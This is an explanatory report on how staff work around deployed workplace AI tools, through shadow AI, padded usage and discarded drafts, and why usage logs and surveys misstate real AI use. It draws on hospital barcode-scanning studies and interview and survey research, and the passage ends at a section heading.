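# How to tell when staff are working around a deployed AI system

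## What does a usage log show, and how can it stop reflecting real work?

Staff work around a workplace AI system when they do the work their employer bought it for without it, or when they run it but don't let it contribute to their work. A claims handler at an insurance company might paste a file into a chatbot on a private account because it writes better letters than the company's tool. Another might open the company's tool each morning, ask it something trivial and close it. Employers rarely see either happen, so most judgements about whether staff use an AI system, and whether they use it safely, start from the usage log that the tool generates automatically.

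The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The *provider* is the company that builds or sells it. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff can be both deployer and provider. The *approved tool* is the system that the deployer has authorised and whose use it logs. The *usage log*, or telemetry, is the automatic record of who used that tool, when, how much and, in some systems, for what.

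### What the log records

Providers define "active" use differently. According to its documentation for the Microsoft 365 Copilot usage report, Microsoft counts an employee as active after one intentional action, such as submitting a prompt, but does not count clicking the icon that opens the Copilot pane in Word. Since December 2025, the report has also counted people who only view certain documents that Copilot's meeting assistant wrote. Microsoft keeps a separate audit log for security and legal purposes and warns that totals built from it may not match the usage report, so the number of prompts an analyst finds can depend on which record they use.

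OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a "Workplace health" panel whose weekly figure is the number of people who sent at least one message. Administrators can also see the broad categories of task that conversations fall into, but the analytics pages do not show them the messages. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Analytics API reference guide* lists fields for messages, conversations and uploaded files in chat, and for the company's coding tool, counts of the edits that users accepted and rejected. A deployer can therefore learn something about whether staff use the code edits the AI suggests, but almost nothing about whether they use the text it writes in chat.

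Burton-Jones and Straub (2006), in *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, defined the use of any information system as an activity involving a user, a system and a task. They called measures such as used/not used, or hours connected, "lean" because they leave out the task. In their study of usage and task performance, a poor choice of measure could lead a researcher to the opposite conclusion. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, makes the equivalent complaint about AI dashboards, which show both an employee who samples an assistant twice a week and one whose whole job has changed around it as active users.

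### From task to record

Suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers a tool that reads a claim file and drafts an assessment. An *eligible task* is any piece of work the deployer meant the tool for, whether or not anyone uses the tool on it. When an eligible claim arrives, the handler opens the tool and requests an assessment. The tool produces a draft, which the handler reads, corrects and relies on before filing the result in the claims system.

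The usage log normally records only the middle steps of this sequence, which are the session, the request and the output. The claim's arrival and the final decision are recorded in the claims system, and the handler's reliance on the draft may leave no record. A deployer who reads "8,000 assisted claims" on a dashboard has observed 8,000 sessions and inferred the other steps. This report uses *routing around* as the general name for behaviour that makes this inference unreliable. It can break the sequence at several points.

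In *bypass*, the handler does the claim by hand or with another tool, so the approved tool's log gains no entry. If the other tool is an AI system that the organisation has not approved, this is *shadow AI*, a form of shadow IT, the older term for any technology that staff adopt without approval. Young points out that people who never use a tool generate no rows in its log, so counting them requires joining the log to a list of everyone with access. That list still doesn't show how many tasks the tool could have been used for. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, has a better measure for its AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, because it counts eligible consultations. In *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the scribe's vendor, report that 84% of trained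 clinicians had used it at least once. They also report that it ran in 70% of eligible consultations after a year, though that figure covers only clinicians who had used it at least 50 times.

Even a usage rate with the right denominator doesn't explain why staff didn't use a tool. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a 2025 hospital pilot in which clinicians used a scribe in 5,403 of 8,100 visits. Neither the hospital nor the vendor recorded why clinicians didn't use it in the other 2,697.

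In *manufactured use*, also known as gaming, someone opens a session and makes a request only to raise a count, with no task behind it. At a medical-device company that required 200 queries a month from each employee, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Less Is More* that 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

*Partial use* breaks the sequence late. The task and the request are real, but the handler discards the output, largely rewrites it or approves it unread. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies at a Dutch hospital that offered its doctors AI-drafted responses to patients. Doctors started from the draft in 529 replies (58%), but only 227 of those, or 25% of the total, passed a threshold of a 10% word match between the draft and the message sent. A log of opened drafts would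 therefore have shown more than twice as much use as a log of drafts that visibly shaped the reply. Some of the difference may be because doctors could have opened a draft by accident when they wanted a blank page, and the 10% threshold was the researchers' own choice.

### Log validity and log coverage

These breaks produce two kinds of error. The log can include activity that was not work, and it can omit work that happened. Survey researchers have long distinguished the two, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies the distinction to the digital traces people leave on online platforms. It separates measurement errors, where a trace does not mean what the analyst thinks it means, from representation errors, where the people or events on the platform differ from those the analyst wants to study. It also notes that such traces are usually free of the distortions that come from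 asking people questions, because people do not know they are being studied. A workplace log can lose that advantage when staff have a usage target, because they know what their employer counts.

Each error has its own fraction:

- **Log validity** = logged uses in which the tool really contributed to the work ÷ all logged uses.
- **Log coverage** = AI-assisted work really done with the approved tool ÷ all AI-assisted work, whatever the tool.

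The coverage problem also affects research on AI use. *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses logs from JetBrains, a maker of programming software, to compare programmers who use AI with those who do not. It counts only the use of JetBrains' own assistant as AI use, so a programmer who relied all day on a competitor's assistant could be classed as a non-user.

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, all of them eligible, and its log shows 8,000 as assisted.

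| What happened in the approved tool | Claims | In the log? | Did the tool contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler relied on the draft | 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Handler discarded the draft | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Handler opened a session only for the count | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| No session | 2,000 | No | No |

The tool contributed nothing to 5,000 claims. Handlers settled 2,500 of them with an outside AI tool and the other 2,500 by hand.

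Apparent use is 8,000 ÷ 10,000, or 80%. Log validity is 5,000 ÷ 8,000, or 62.5%. Multiplying the two gives the approved tool's real share of the work, 50%. Staff used AI on 7,500 claims, 5,000 with the approved tool and 2,500 with the outside one, so log coverage is 5,000 ÷ 7,500, or 66.7%.

AI of one kind or another helped with 7,500 claims, or 75% of the total. The dashboard's figure of 80% is close to this only because two errors in the log nearly cancel. The log has 3,000 entries too many and misses 2,500 claims that handlers did with the outside tool. If the insurer compared its dashboard with an honest estimate of how often its handlers use AI, the figures would roughly agree, even though a third of the AI-assisted work would still be running through a system the insurer has never examined.

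The two groups of claims also overlap. Handlers used the outside tool on 2,500 claims, but only 2,000 claims had no session in the approved tool. At least 500 claims therefore appear in the log even though handlers used the outside tool to decide them. Matching every claim to a session would not identify them.

Either fraction can mislead when read alone. Suppose the insurer dropped its usage target, the 2,000 empty sessions disappeared and nothing else changed. Apparent use would fall to 60% and log validity would rise to 83.3%, so the dashboard would show less use even though the log had become more accurate. If the insurer instead blocked the outside tool and handlers did those 2,500 claims by hand, coverage would rise to 100% because the log would include all the remaining AI-assisted work, but the approved tool would still contribute to only half the claims. Neither fraction includes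 work done by hand, which can be detected only by counting eligible tasks.

### Hard cases

A handler who sends the same prompt twice may be padding their usage, or may have received a poor first answer. Gong and colleagues classed a query as repeated when it exactly duplicated one the same employee had sent earlier that month, and they concede that people do repeat queries in the hope of a better answer. They read most of the repetition as gaming because it clustered near the monthly deadline and fell when the company lowered the target, although the tool had not changed. This pattern is good evidence of gaming across a workforce, but weak evidence of why any one person repeated a prompt. Counting assisted claims instead of prompts removes part of the difficulty, because an honest retry on the same claim doesn't raise the count.

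A handler who reads a draft and rightly rejects it has done what a deployer should want. By the definition above, this is still partial use, and it lowers log validity because the tool's output did not go into the decision. Partial use therefore describes only what happened to the output, not how well the employee worked. The insurer's 1,000 discarded drafts might have been bad advice that handlers caught, or drafts that nobody read, and the usual log entry is the same in both cases. Young proposes recording a "disposition" for each use, meaning whether a person accepted the output, overrode it, passed the case to a colleague or abandoned it. Young has not built this part of the scheme, and notes that production systems often fail to link a later human action to the earlier output.

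In the reverse case, the handler approves the tool's draft without reading it. The log entry counts as valid because the tool did contribute, arguably too much, so high log validity is not evidence of careful review. This is still partial use, because the deployer was relying on a person to check the work and that check never happened.

Staff may also use the approved tool for an unapproved purpose, as when a handler uses the claims assistant to draft a reply to a job applicant. The session is in the log, so this is not bypass, and the handler did not open it to raise the count, so it is not manufactured use. Because the task was not eligible, it belongs outside both the 10,000 claims and the 8,000 sessions, but a deployer that counts sessions without tying them to claims will wrongly include it in the 8,000. Such use may still matter a good deal for safety. The AI Act calls part of this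 problem "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. However, the provider specifies the "intended purpose" under the Act, while the deployer decides which tasks are eligible, so a use can be acceptable to one and not to the other.

### Why the change goes unnoticed

When staff work around a tool, they don't trigger the error message or help desk call that a crash would. *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani, 2025) adopts the information-systems scholar Gasser's definition of a *workaround*, which includes avoiding a system and "relying on an alternative means of accomplishing work". The work still gets done, so nobody downstream has cause to complain. The paper gives the example of a user who types irrelevant data into a required field to get past it. The software keeps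 working correctly, but its data become unreliable. Staff have their own reasons for not mentioning a workaround, from a tool that fits the job badly to a target they would rather not discuss. The resulting errors in the log carry over into any safety figure that the deployer calculates per logged use.

The headline number can also stay the same when reliance on the tool changes. Young simulated two groups of users. In one, the tool had changed the work of about a quarter of them. In the other, people used it regularly but shallowly, and it had changed nobody's work. At least 98% of both groups became regular users, and the shallow group would have scored slightly higher on a dashboard of active users. Nobody has yet tested Young's thresholds on a real workforce, but such a difference can be invisible on a dashboard under ordinary conditions. Suppose that a year earlier the insurer's handlers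 had relied on 7,000 drafts, discarded 1,000 and opened no empty sessions. The dashboard would have shown 80% then as well.

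## Why do staff work around a tool they have been given?

The insurer's log doesn't show why its handlers came to rely on fewer drafts. Researchers have only begun to study that question for workplace AI, but staff have been working around office and hospital software for decades. In some studies of that older software, observers stood beside people at work and wrote down what they did, which gives those studies an advantage over any log.

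### From obstacle to workaround

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on more than 300 articles to give a general account of how workarounds come about. It defines a workaround as a deliberate change to an existing way of working that gets someone past what they believe is keeping them from a goal. The goal may be the employer's or the person's own, and the obstacle may be a broken device, a slow procedure or a manager's expectation. The definition covers both a claims handler who pastes a file into a private chatbot and one who opens empty sessions to meet a usage target. It excludes accidents and mistakes because people don't make them to reach a goal.

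The process starts with goals, which may differ between staff and employer. Economists use agency theory to study how an employer can get staff to act in its interests. Alter instead studies how people with some freedom in their work decide whether to follow the prescribed method. Sometimes they fully share the employer's goal but depart from the method because it doesn't achieve that goal.

Staff also work around tools that obstruct their work. Alter cites an international hotel chain that limited its employees' email attachments to a few megabytes and blocked social networks, which its sales and marketing staff needed to reach customers. Some of them quietly used the faster network reserved for guests.

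Staff work around an obstacle only if they think they need to, and they can be wrong. In another of Alter's cases, staff who didn't know where the software stored credit card details typed them into an unrelated field. Better software would not have helped them, because the problem was that they didn't know how to use what they had.

The person can then choose a workaround only if they can think of one and carry it out. Alter expects fewer inappropriate workarounds where rewards align employees' interests with the organisation's, and expects the quality of the employer's controls to affect whether anyone notices the rest. Tighter control can also prompt workarounds. When a quality control group in one organisation insisted on detailed project plans, staff filled in some of the forms with invalid data to gain time.

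A workaround usually lets the work carry on at first, but other consequences may take longer to appear. Hospital, accounting and factory staff have often logged in once and let colleagues use the same session, which saves time but makes the system attribute several people's work to one of them. In an AI usage log, the same habit would make a whole team look like a single heavy user. Workarounds can also outlast their causes. Engineers at one factory installed a temporary manual procedure while they fixed a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it and wouldn't let the engineers remove it, so the factory never made full use of the machine's precision. Similarly, staff who have stopped using a bad AI tool may not come back after the deployer repairs it.

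Alter's theory is better at sorting workarounds than at predicting them. Alter searched for articles that described workarounds, so these articles show how varied workarounds are but can't show which causes are common. In *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) also found that researchers had used the word for different kinds of behaviour, and they question some of the resulting theory for that reason.

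### Shadow IT and what managers know about it

Workarounds can grow into shadow IT, such as a private spreadsheet or database that staff keep because the official system lacks a function or is too rigid. Getting rid of a shadow system doesn't fix the problem that led staff to create it. Alter describes a firm that got rid of many of its shadow systems when it installed a single company-wide software package, but such systems later reappeared in its business units.

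Senior managers can underestimate how often staff use workarounds because the people directly below them have reasons to keep quiet. At the hotel chain, a marketing manager paid personally for a private network connection with the tacit support of an immediate boss and the hotel's general manager, though head office might not have known. Alter also cites a company where first-line managers helped sales staff adjust what they entered in the sales database so that everyone looked good to senior management.

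Managers who tolerate workarounds have often weighed the benefits against the risks. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (Röder, Wiesche and colleagues, 2014) studied two organisations and found that managers' willingness to allow a workaround depended on the efficiency they expected from it, the compliance risk it exposed them to and how weak they thought the official process was. An employer that asks its middle managers how much shadow AI there is may therefore be asking people who have already decided to permit it.

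### Barcode scanning in hospitals

The best measurements of workarounds come from hospital wards. In barcode medication administration, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging. The computer compares both with the prescription, warns the nurse if they don't match and logs the result. Like an AI usage log, this record is useful only to the extent that its entries reflect what staff actually did.

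Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, joined a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of logs covering more than 300,000 medication administrations. They identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they added or altered a step, for example by muting the alarms.

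Several of these workarounds recorded a check that nobody had made as intended. Nurses printed spare copies of patients' barcodes and fixed them to doorframes, carts or their own belts. When a nurse scanned a copy, the computer recorded that the nurse had identified the patient, even if the nurse was standing in the corridor. If a dose came in several packages, some nurses scanned one package repeatedly, so the system registered a full and correct dose even if another package held a different drug. Hospitals often required a second nurse to confirm high-risk medicines, but some second nurses confirmed without looking.

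Nurses could also override the system openly, and did so for 10.3% of the medicines they charted. Koppel and colleagues caution that the override data don't measure how often workarounds occurred. A nurse who scanned a barcode on a doorframe did not need to override anything, and the log would show a normal scan. In about three-quarters of the medication overrides, the only reason nurses gave was that the barcode would not scan, which doesn't show whether the cause was a torn label, a faulty scanner or something else.

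The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes. Batteries died, carts didn't fit into patients' rooms, and patients chewed their wristbands. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because labels reminding nurses to scan them had been stuck on top. Nurses also skipped their own visual checks because they trusted the scanner to catch any mistake, much as a claims handler might approve an AI draft unread. Slow or difficult scanning procedures contributed to 14 of the 15 types of workaround, and a nurse might give a medicine without scanning it for any of 19 reasons. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of qualitative studies, still lists interruptions, unreliable devices and a poor fit with clinical routines as barriers.

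Koppel and colleagues identified errors that each workaround could allow, but did not measure whether those errors followed. A Dutch team measured this in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018). Trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses at four hospitals and recorded 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew the students were watching them but not exactly what they were recording. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

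That result doesn't establish that workarounds caused the errors. Workload could have produced both. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis of the same observations, found that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer. When comparing error rates, the team had originally planned to adjust for factors including the ward, the time of day and the number of drugs, but not staffing. Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors and wrong doses 6%. The observers were supposed to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to.

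The same analysis gives the clearest evidence on when people work around a system. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning round, and higher on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays. Neither a nurse's experience nor the share of medicines that came with a barcode made a significant difference. This pattern is more consistent with work pressure than with newcomers still learning the system, although the confidence interval for the staffing result is wide (2.9 to 10.8).

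Workarounds were also far more common than the researchers had assumed. The study's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), used a rate of 8% to calculate how many administrations to observe. The observers found that 3,633 administrations, or 62.7%, involved at least one workaround. The 8% was a planning assumption and not a careful forecast, but it came from specialists, so a manager's guess about an unobserved workforce deserves little confidence.

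The protocol also describes a hospital where inaccurate records were official policy. If a patient was asleep or away, nurses were instructed to leave the medicine at the bedside, register it as given and check on it at two in the morning. The researchers defined a workaround as a departure from the local protocol, so following this instruction did not count as one, even though the log would show a dose that the patient might not have taken.

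### Shadow AI in Australian infrastructure

The most detailed study of similar behaviour with AI is *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 people at 27 organisations that run communications, energy, or water and sewerage services. They held one interview per organisation, lasting 45 to 60 minutes. They recruited the interviewees, mostly executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams, through professional networks. Three researchers coded the first six transcripts together, then divided up the rest and settled differences by discussion.

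Participants at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One participant estimated that 80% or 90% of people used it, and another admitted to using it for a technical report. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations or get help with code. Nobody reported the use of unapproved AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves.

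The study lists seven drivers, which fit Alter's sequence quite well. Staff's goal was usually to save time. The obstacles included 1980s databases and planning cycles of four or five years, which left organisations unable to buy approved tools when staff wanted them. Choosing a workaround was easy because, as one participant noted, everybody has Google's Gemini on their phone. Executives' enthusiasm for AI made experimenting seem allowed, and few organisations had trained staff on shadow AI or knew much about AI themselves. The seventh driver was a gap in the rules. Vendors switched on AI features in software the organisation had already approved, and employees used them on data they were entitled to see, in ways nobody had assessed.

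Participants thought approved tools reduced this behaviour but did not end it. Many of the organisations had introduced Microsoft Copilot, but staff kept using ChatGPT and other public tools alongside it. Some found the approved tool less capable or harder to access. Others had started using public tools earlier. One participant said staff were already using ChatGPT by the time the organisation wrote its policies, and attributed their continued use to inertia. Some managers also chose to wait before acting, consistent with Röder and colleagues' findings. One expected to block public tools only after staff had a company version.

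Most participants doubted that a ban would work. They expected staff to move to personal devices, where the organisation couldn't see their AI use or discuss it with them. This prediction is reasonable, but the study didn't measure AI use before and after a ban. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly. Its staff may have stopped using them or switched to their phones, and its managers would probably have reported no shadow AI either way.

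Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the overall effect "assurance erosion". Regulators of essential services expect an operator to know which systems it runs, observe what they do and reconstruct events after an incident. Informal AI use gradually weakens the operator's ability to do this, even while its paperwork remains in order. Staff may send data to an outside service, or an administrator may install an AI model without review. The problem can also arise inside approved software. One participant described an AI analysis that could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. Log coverage wouldn't reveal this, because the analysis ran in the approved tool.

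Participants had seen some privacy breaches but no major incident, and several took this as a sign that the risk was small. The researchers argue instead that people stop worrying about minor breaches when they happen repeatedly without visible harm. The interviews are not enough to tell who is right, because an organisation that doesn't record how staff use AI would also struggle to trace a bad decision back to it.

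More basically, the study relies on what senior people believe about their staff. A few cited monitoring data, including one whose logs showed a huge volume of documents going to ChatGPT, but the researchers did not measure rates of use. The choice of participants probably affected the list of causes too. The seven drivers do not include fear of being judged, which employees would hide from their managers, or pressure to meet usage targets, which managers set. The interviewers also asked about unapproved AI, so they were unlikely to hear about staff who ignored AI altogether or ran the approved tool for show.

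### When the workaround is better

Some workarounds improve the work. Alter describes engineers who knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the data as if the pipes would run cold. Following the instructions would have produced a worse design. Koppel and colleagues accept that a nurse may be right to give an urgently needed drug without stopping to scan it, and they describe workarounds as potentially beneficial, neutral or dangerous. Niazkhani, Pirnejad and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating the medication process in the context of CPOE use*, also found that some workarounds in computerised prescribing protected patients or kept work moving, while others took up staff time or put patients at risk.

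Alter argues that workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when the people who devise them don't know the reason for the existing routine. The engineers knew what their software got wrong, but an employee who pastes a customer's file into a public chatbot may know that it writes a better letter without knowing where the file goes.

Even a good workaround can make records misleading or incomplete. The engineers' files described hot pipes as cold, which would mislead anyone who later used the data without knowing about the workaround. When a claims handler rightly distrusts the approved tool and does a difficult claim by hand, the decision is better, but the deployer gets no sign that the tool fails on such claims. The handler is also unlikely to report the problem if the deployer treats every workaround as misconduct.

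### What each motive leaves in the log

Different motives should leave different patterns. The table matches each motive to the pattern it might leave among the insurer's claims handlers. These pairings are inferences from the research above, and each pattern has at least one innocent explanation.

| Motive | What the handler does | Likely pattern in the usage log | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
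| The tool is poor | Tries it, discards the drafts, then gives up | Early use followed by a steady decline | Fewer suitable claims |
| A feature is missing | Uses the tool except where it can't do the job | A gap for one type of claim, shared by most handlers | The insurer never meant the tool for those claims |
| There is a usage target | Opens sessions with no task behind them | Repeated or trivial prompts near the deadline | Honest retries, or a busy month-end |
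| Fear of being judged | Uses AI privately and doesn't mention it | Little or no use | The handler works by hand |
| Habit | Keeps using an earlier tool or method | Low use from the first day, whatever the claim type | No training, or trouble logging in |

Of these motives, only the usage target has direct evidence, from the medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied. Missing features and habit appear in the Australian interviews, but only in managers' accounts. Fear of being judged has the least support here and is the hardest to detect. A handler who worries that colleagues will think less of them for relying on AI has a reason to use a private account, and their log in the approved tool would then look the same as that of a colleague who never uses AI.

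Timing may help separate some of these causes. A gap caused by pressure of work should widen when staff are busiest, as it did on the Dutch wards, while one caused by a missing feature should be the same at any hour. If the insurer's handlers skipped the tool mainly on days when each had unusually many claims, and experienced handlers skipped it as often as new ones, the insurer would have more reason to look at its staffing than at its training.

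## How common is AI use outside the log, and can surveys measure it?

An approved tool's log doesn't record the use of other AI tools, so most estimates of how many staff use them come from surveys of staff. These surveys consistently find that such use is common, but their headline figures range from about a quarter to nearly four fifths. Many of the companies that pay for the surveys sell security or AI products to employers.

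### The Melbourne and KPMG study

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne team used online panels matched to each country's population by age, gender and region. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, partly funded the study, but the researchers ran it independently. The workplace figures come from the 32,352 respondents who had jobs.

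Of those who used AI for work, 70% said they used free public tools, 42% used tools their employer provided and 18% paid for public tools themselves. Respondents could choose more than one answer. At least 58% of these AI users therefore used no employer-provided tool, and no employer's usage log would include them. Not all of this was shadow AI, because some employers had no tool to offer and others may have been happy for staff to use public ones. The working respondents also included self-employed people (16%) and business owners (7%), who don't need anyone's approval.

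The questions about misconduct come closer to measuring shadow AI. Of the employees who used AI, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their organisation's policies or guidelines, and 48% had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool. Concealment was even more common, with 61% having avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% having presented AI-generated content as their own.

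These figures count everyone who didn't answer "never". For policy breaches, 13% answered "rarely", so 31% said they broke the rules at least sometimes. The figures also exclude the 27% of employees who never use AI at work, so 44% of users is only about 32% of all employees. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) omits this restriction and gives the figure as 44% of employees.

Breaches were most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. But the comparison covers only people who use AI at work, so it leaves out anyone a ban had kept from using it. Using generative AI despite a ban also breaks policy almost by definition, and employees whose organisation has no policy have few rules to break.

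### Why other surveys disagree

Four company surveys give widely different estimates of shadow AI use. 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) has the lowest figures. Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, found a rate about twice as high, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports a higher rate from a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. The highest estimate comes from IBM. *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* (Lawrence) reports that only 22% of American office workers rely entirely on their employer's AI tools. A reader could easily take this to mean that the other 78% use shadow AI.

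| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 desk workers in six countries | Use of unapproved AI tools | 25% (US) to 30% (Singapore) |
| Cybernews, 2025, in the Journal of Accountancy | Over 1,000 US employees | Use of AI tools without formal approval | 59% |
| PagerDuty, April 2026, in Janke | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at large companies in four countries | Having used AI at work while believing that policy did not permit it | 66% |
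| IBM, undated, in Lawrence | 1,000 full-time US office workers familiar with AI tools | Not relying only on the employer's tools | 78% |

PagerDuty's figure includes anyone who had ever broken the rule, so it should be higher than a figure for current or regular use. IBM's figure doesn't measure unapproved use, because an employer may permit a personal tool. It is also unclear whether the 22% is a share of all workers or only of AI users. Lawrence reports that 80% of the workers use AI, so 58% of workers use some outside tool in the first case and about 62% in the second. Either way, the share is about three fifths, rather than the apparent four fifths.

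"Unapproved" is also a vague category. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of the employees who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it, and only 10% of all employees said their company strictly prohibited such use. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 918 employed Americans, found that 28% could use AI at work but had no formal approval. These people would not all call their tools unapproved.

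Staff may not know the rules well enough to answer survey questions about whether their AI use is allowed. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) analysed interviews with staff at a software organisation. Of the 65 people who answered a standard set of questions, 59 either didn't know of an AI policy or were unclear about its details. In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees who used AI had at some point used it without knowing whether they were allowed to.

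Sponsors can influence survey results through the wording and the choice of headline number. Their influence doesn't explain the whole spread, since 1Password sells security software and published the lowest figures, but company surveys are still worth checking for plausibility. Janke reports that 66% of respondents had used AI outside company policy, and that 48% of those who did faced formal consequences, such as a warning. If so, nearly a third of office workers at large companies had faced formal consequences over AI use. (Janke also describes the 66% as a share of AI users rather than of all respondents, which would lower the result a little.) It seems more likely that some respondents misread the question or answered carelessly.

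Where respondents are recruited can affect the results as much as how the question is worded. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked paid survey-takers whether they had used an AI model to help fill in the survey. On Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, nobody said yes. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 38.8% did, though the researchers suspect that some of them were answering at random.

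Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) has a better sample than the company surveys. The research group surveyed 2,021 American adults in March 2026 through a panel that recruits from randomly selected addresses. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 38% of those with free accounts used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer paid. A substantial amount of work therefore goes through accounts that employers don't pay for. Epoch AI did not report whether employers had approved those accounts, so its survey can't show which of the shadow AI figures is most accurate.

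### Staff who exaggerate their AI use

Surveys can also overstate AI use, because some employers reward it. McEachran (2026), in *Faking it*, reports a survey by Visier, a workforce analytics company, in which 48% of 1,000 American workers admitted exaggerating their AI usage or expertise to colleagues or leaders. That 48% may include workers who exaggerated their expertise but not their usage.

Omni Calculator asked a narrower question and got a much lower figure. Ten per cent of workers had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. Only 4% of the same people ticked a similar statement in a list of behaviours. The list covered only occasions when AI was available or encouraged, which may explain part of the difference, but the format probably mattered too. In the same survey, 26% had avoided or refused to use AI for a task without telling their manager or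 team.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, describes a survey of 2,037 working Americans for WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting was 28.3%, down from 45.2% a year earlier. WalkMe attributes the drop to workers becoming more comfortable with AI. They may also have become less willing to admit to pretending, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

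All these people told a pollster that they had misled their managers. An employer running the same survey would be asking on those managers' behalf, and would probably get the same exaggerated answers the managers did.

Employees can have reasons to exaggerate their AI use to one person and hide it from another. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 American office workers rated an imaginary colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even when the work was identical. This supports the idea that some people use AI privately because they fear being judged, a motive that did not come up in the Australian infrastructure interviews. However, the participants were judging an imaginary person, and about three quarters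 of workers in Atlassian's research said they were open about using AI.

A handler at the insurer might therefore overstate their use of the approved tool and deny using any other. Averaging the two answers wouldn't correct either one, because they answer different questions.

### What people misremember

Even people who answer honestly can misreport their own use. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of how they used AI chatbots with chat histories they had donated. Only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites a study in which Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited it. A worker could similarly overstate hours of AI use while forgetting many short requests.

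Both examples concern personal use, and the evidence on workplace assistants is thinner. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of Microsoft Copilot users at work, found that people often felt they underused the tool, but it left comparing this impression with their actual usage to future research. Employees may misjudge their use by a wide margin, and some may overestimate it while others underestimate it.

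### Asking sensitive questions

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare each person's answers with records of what they did. In one study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it.

Bursztyn and colleagues give three reasons why people misreport. They may fear a penalty, worry about what others will think, or not want to admit something to themselves. A handler who expects to be disciplined for using an outside chatbot has reason to hide it. A promise of confidentiality would not help with a handler who is proud of writing good letters unaided and may not want to admit to themselves that they used one.

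Anonymous online surveys are the simplest remedy for the first two. After a local election in Norway, researchers randomly assigned people to a phone or web survey and checked their answers about voting against the electoral register. Overreporting was 4.2% by phone and 2.8% online. However, people have to believe the promise of anonymity, and stressing it too much can make them suspicious. The promise may also be false. Postcode, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans, according to a study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite. At the insurer, team, grade and length of service might identify most handlers.

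A short introduction, such as "People vary in which AI tools they find useful for claims," can also make an awkward answer seem normal. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping it under 25 words and avoiding moral language. The evidence that such introductions help is mixed.

### Asking about colleagues

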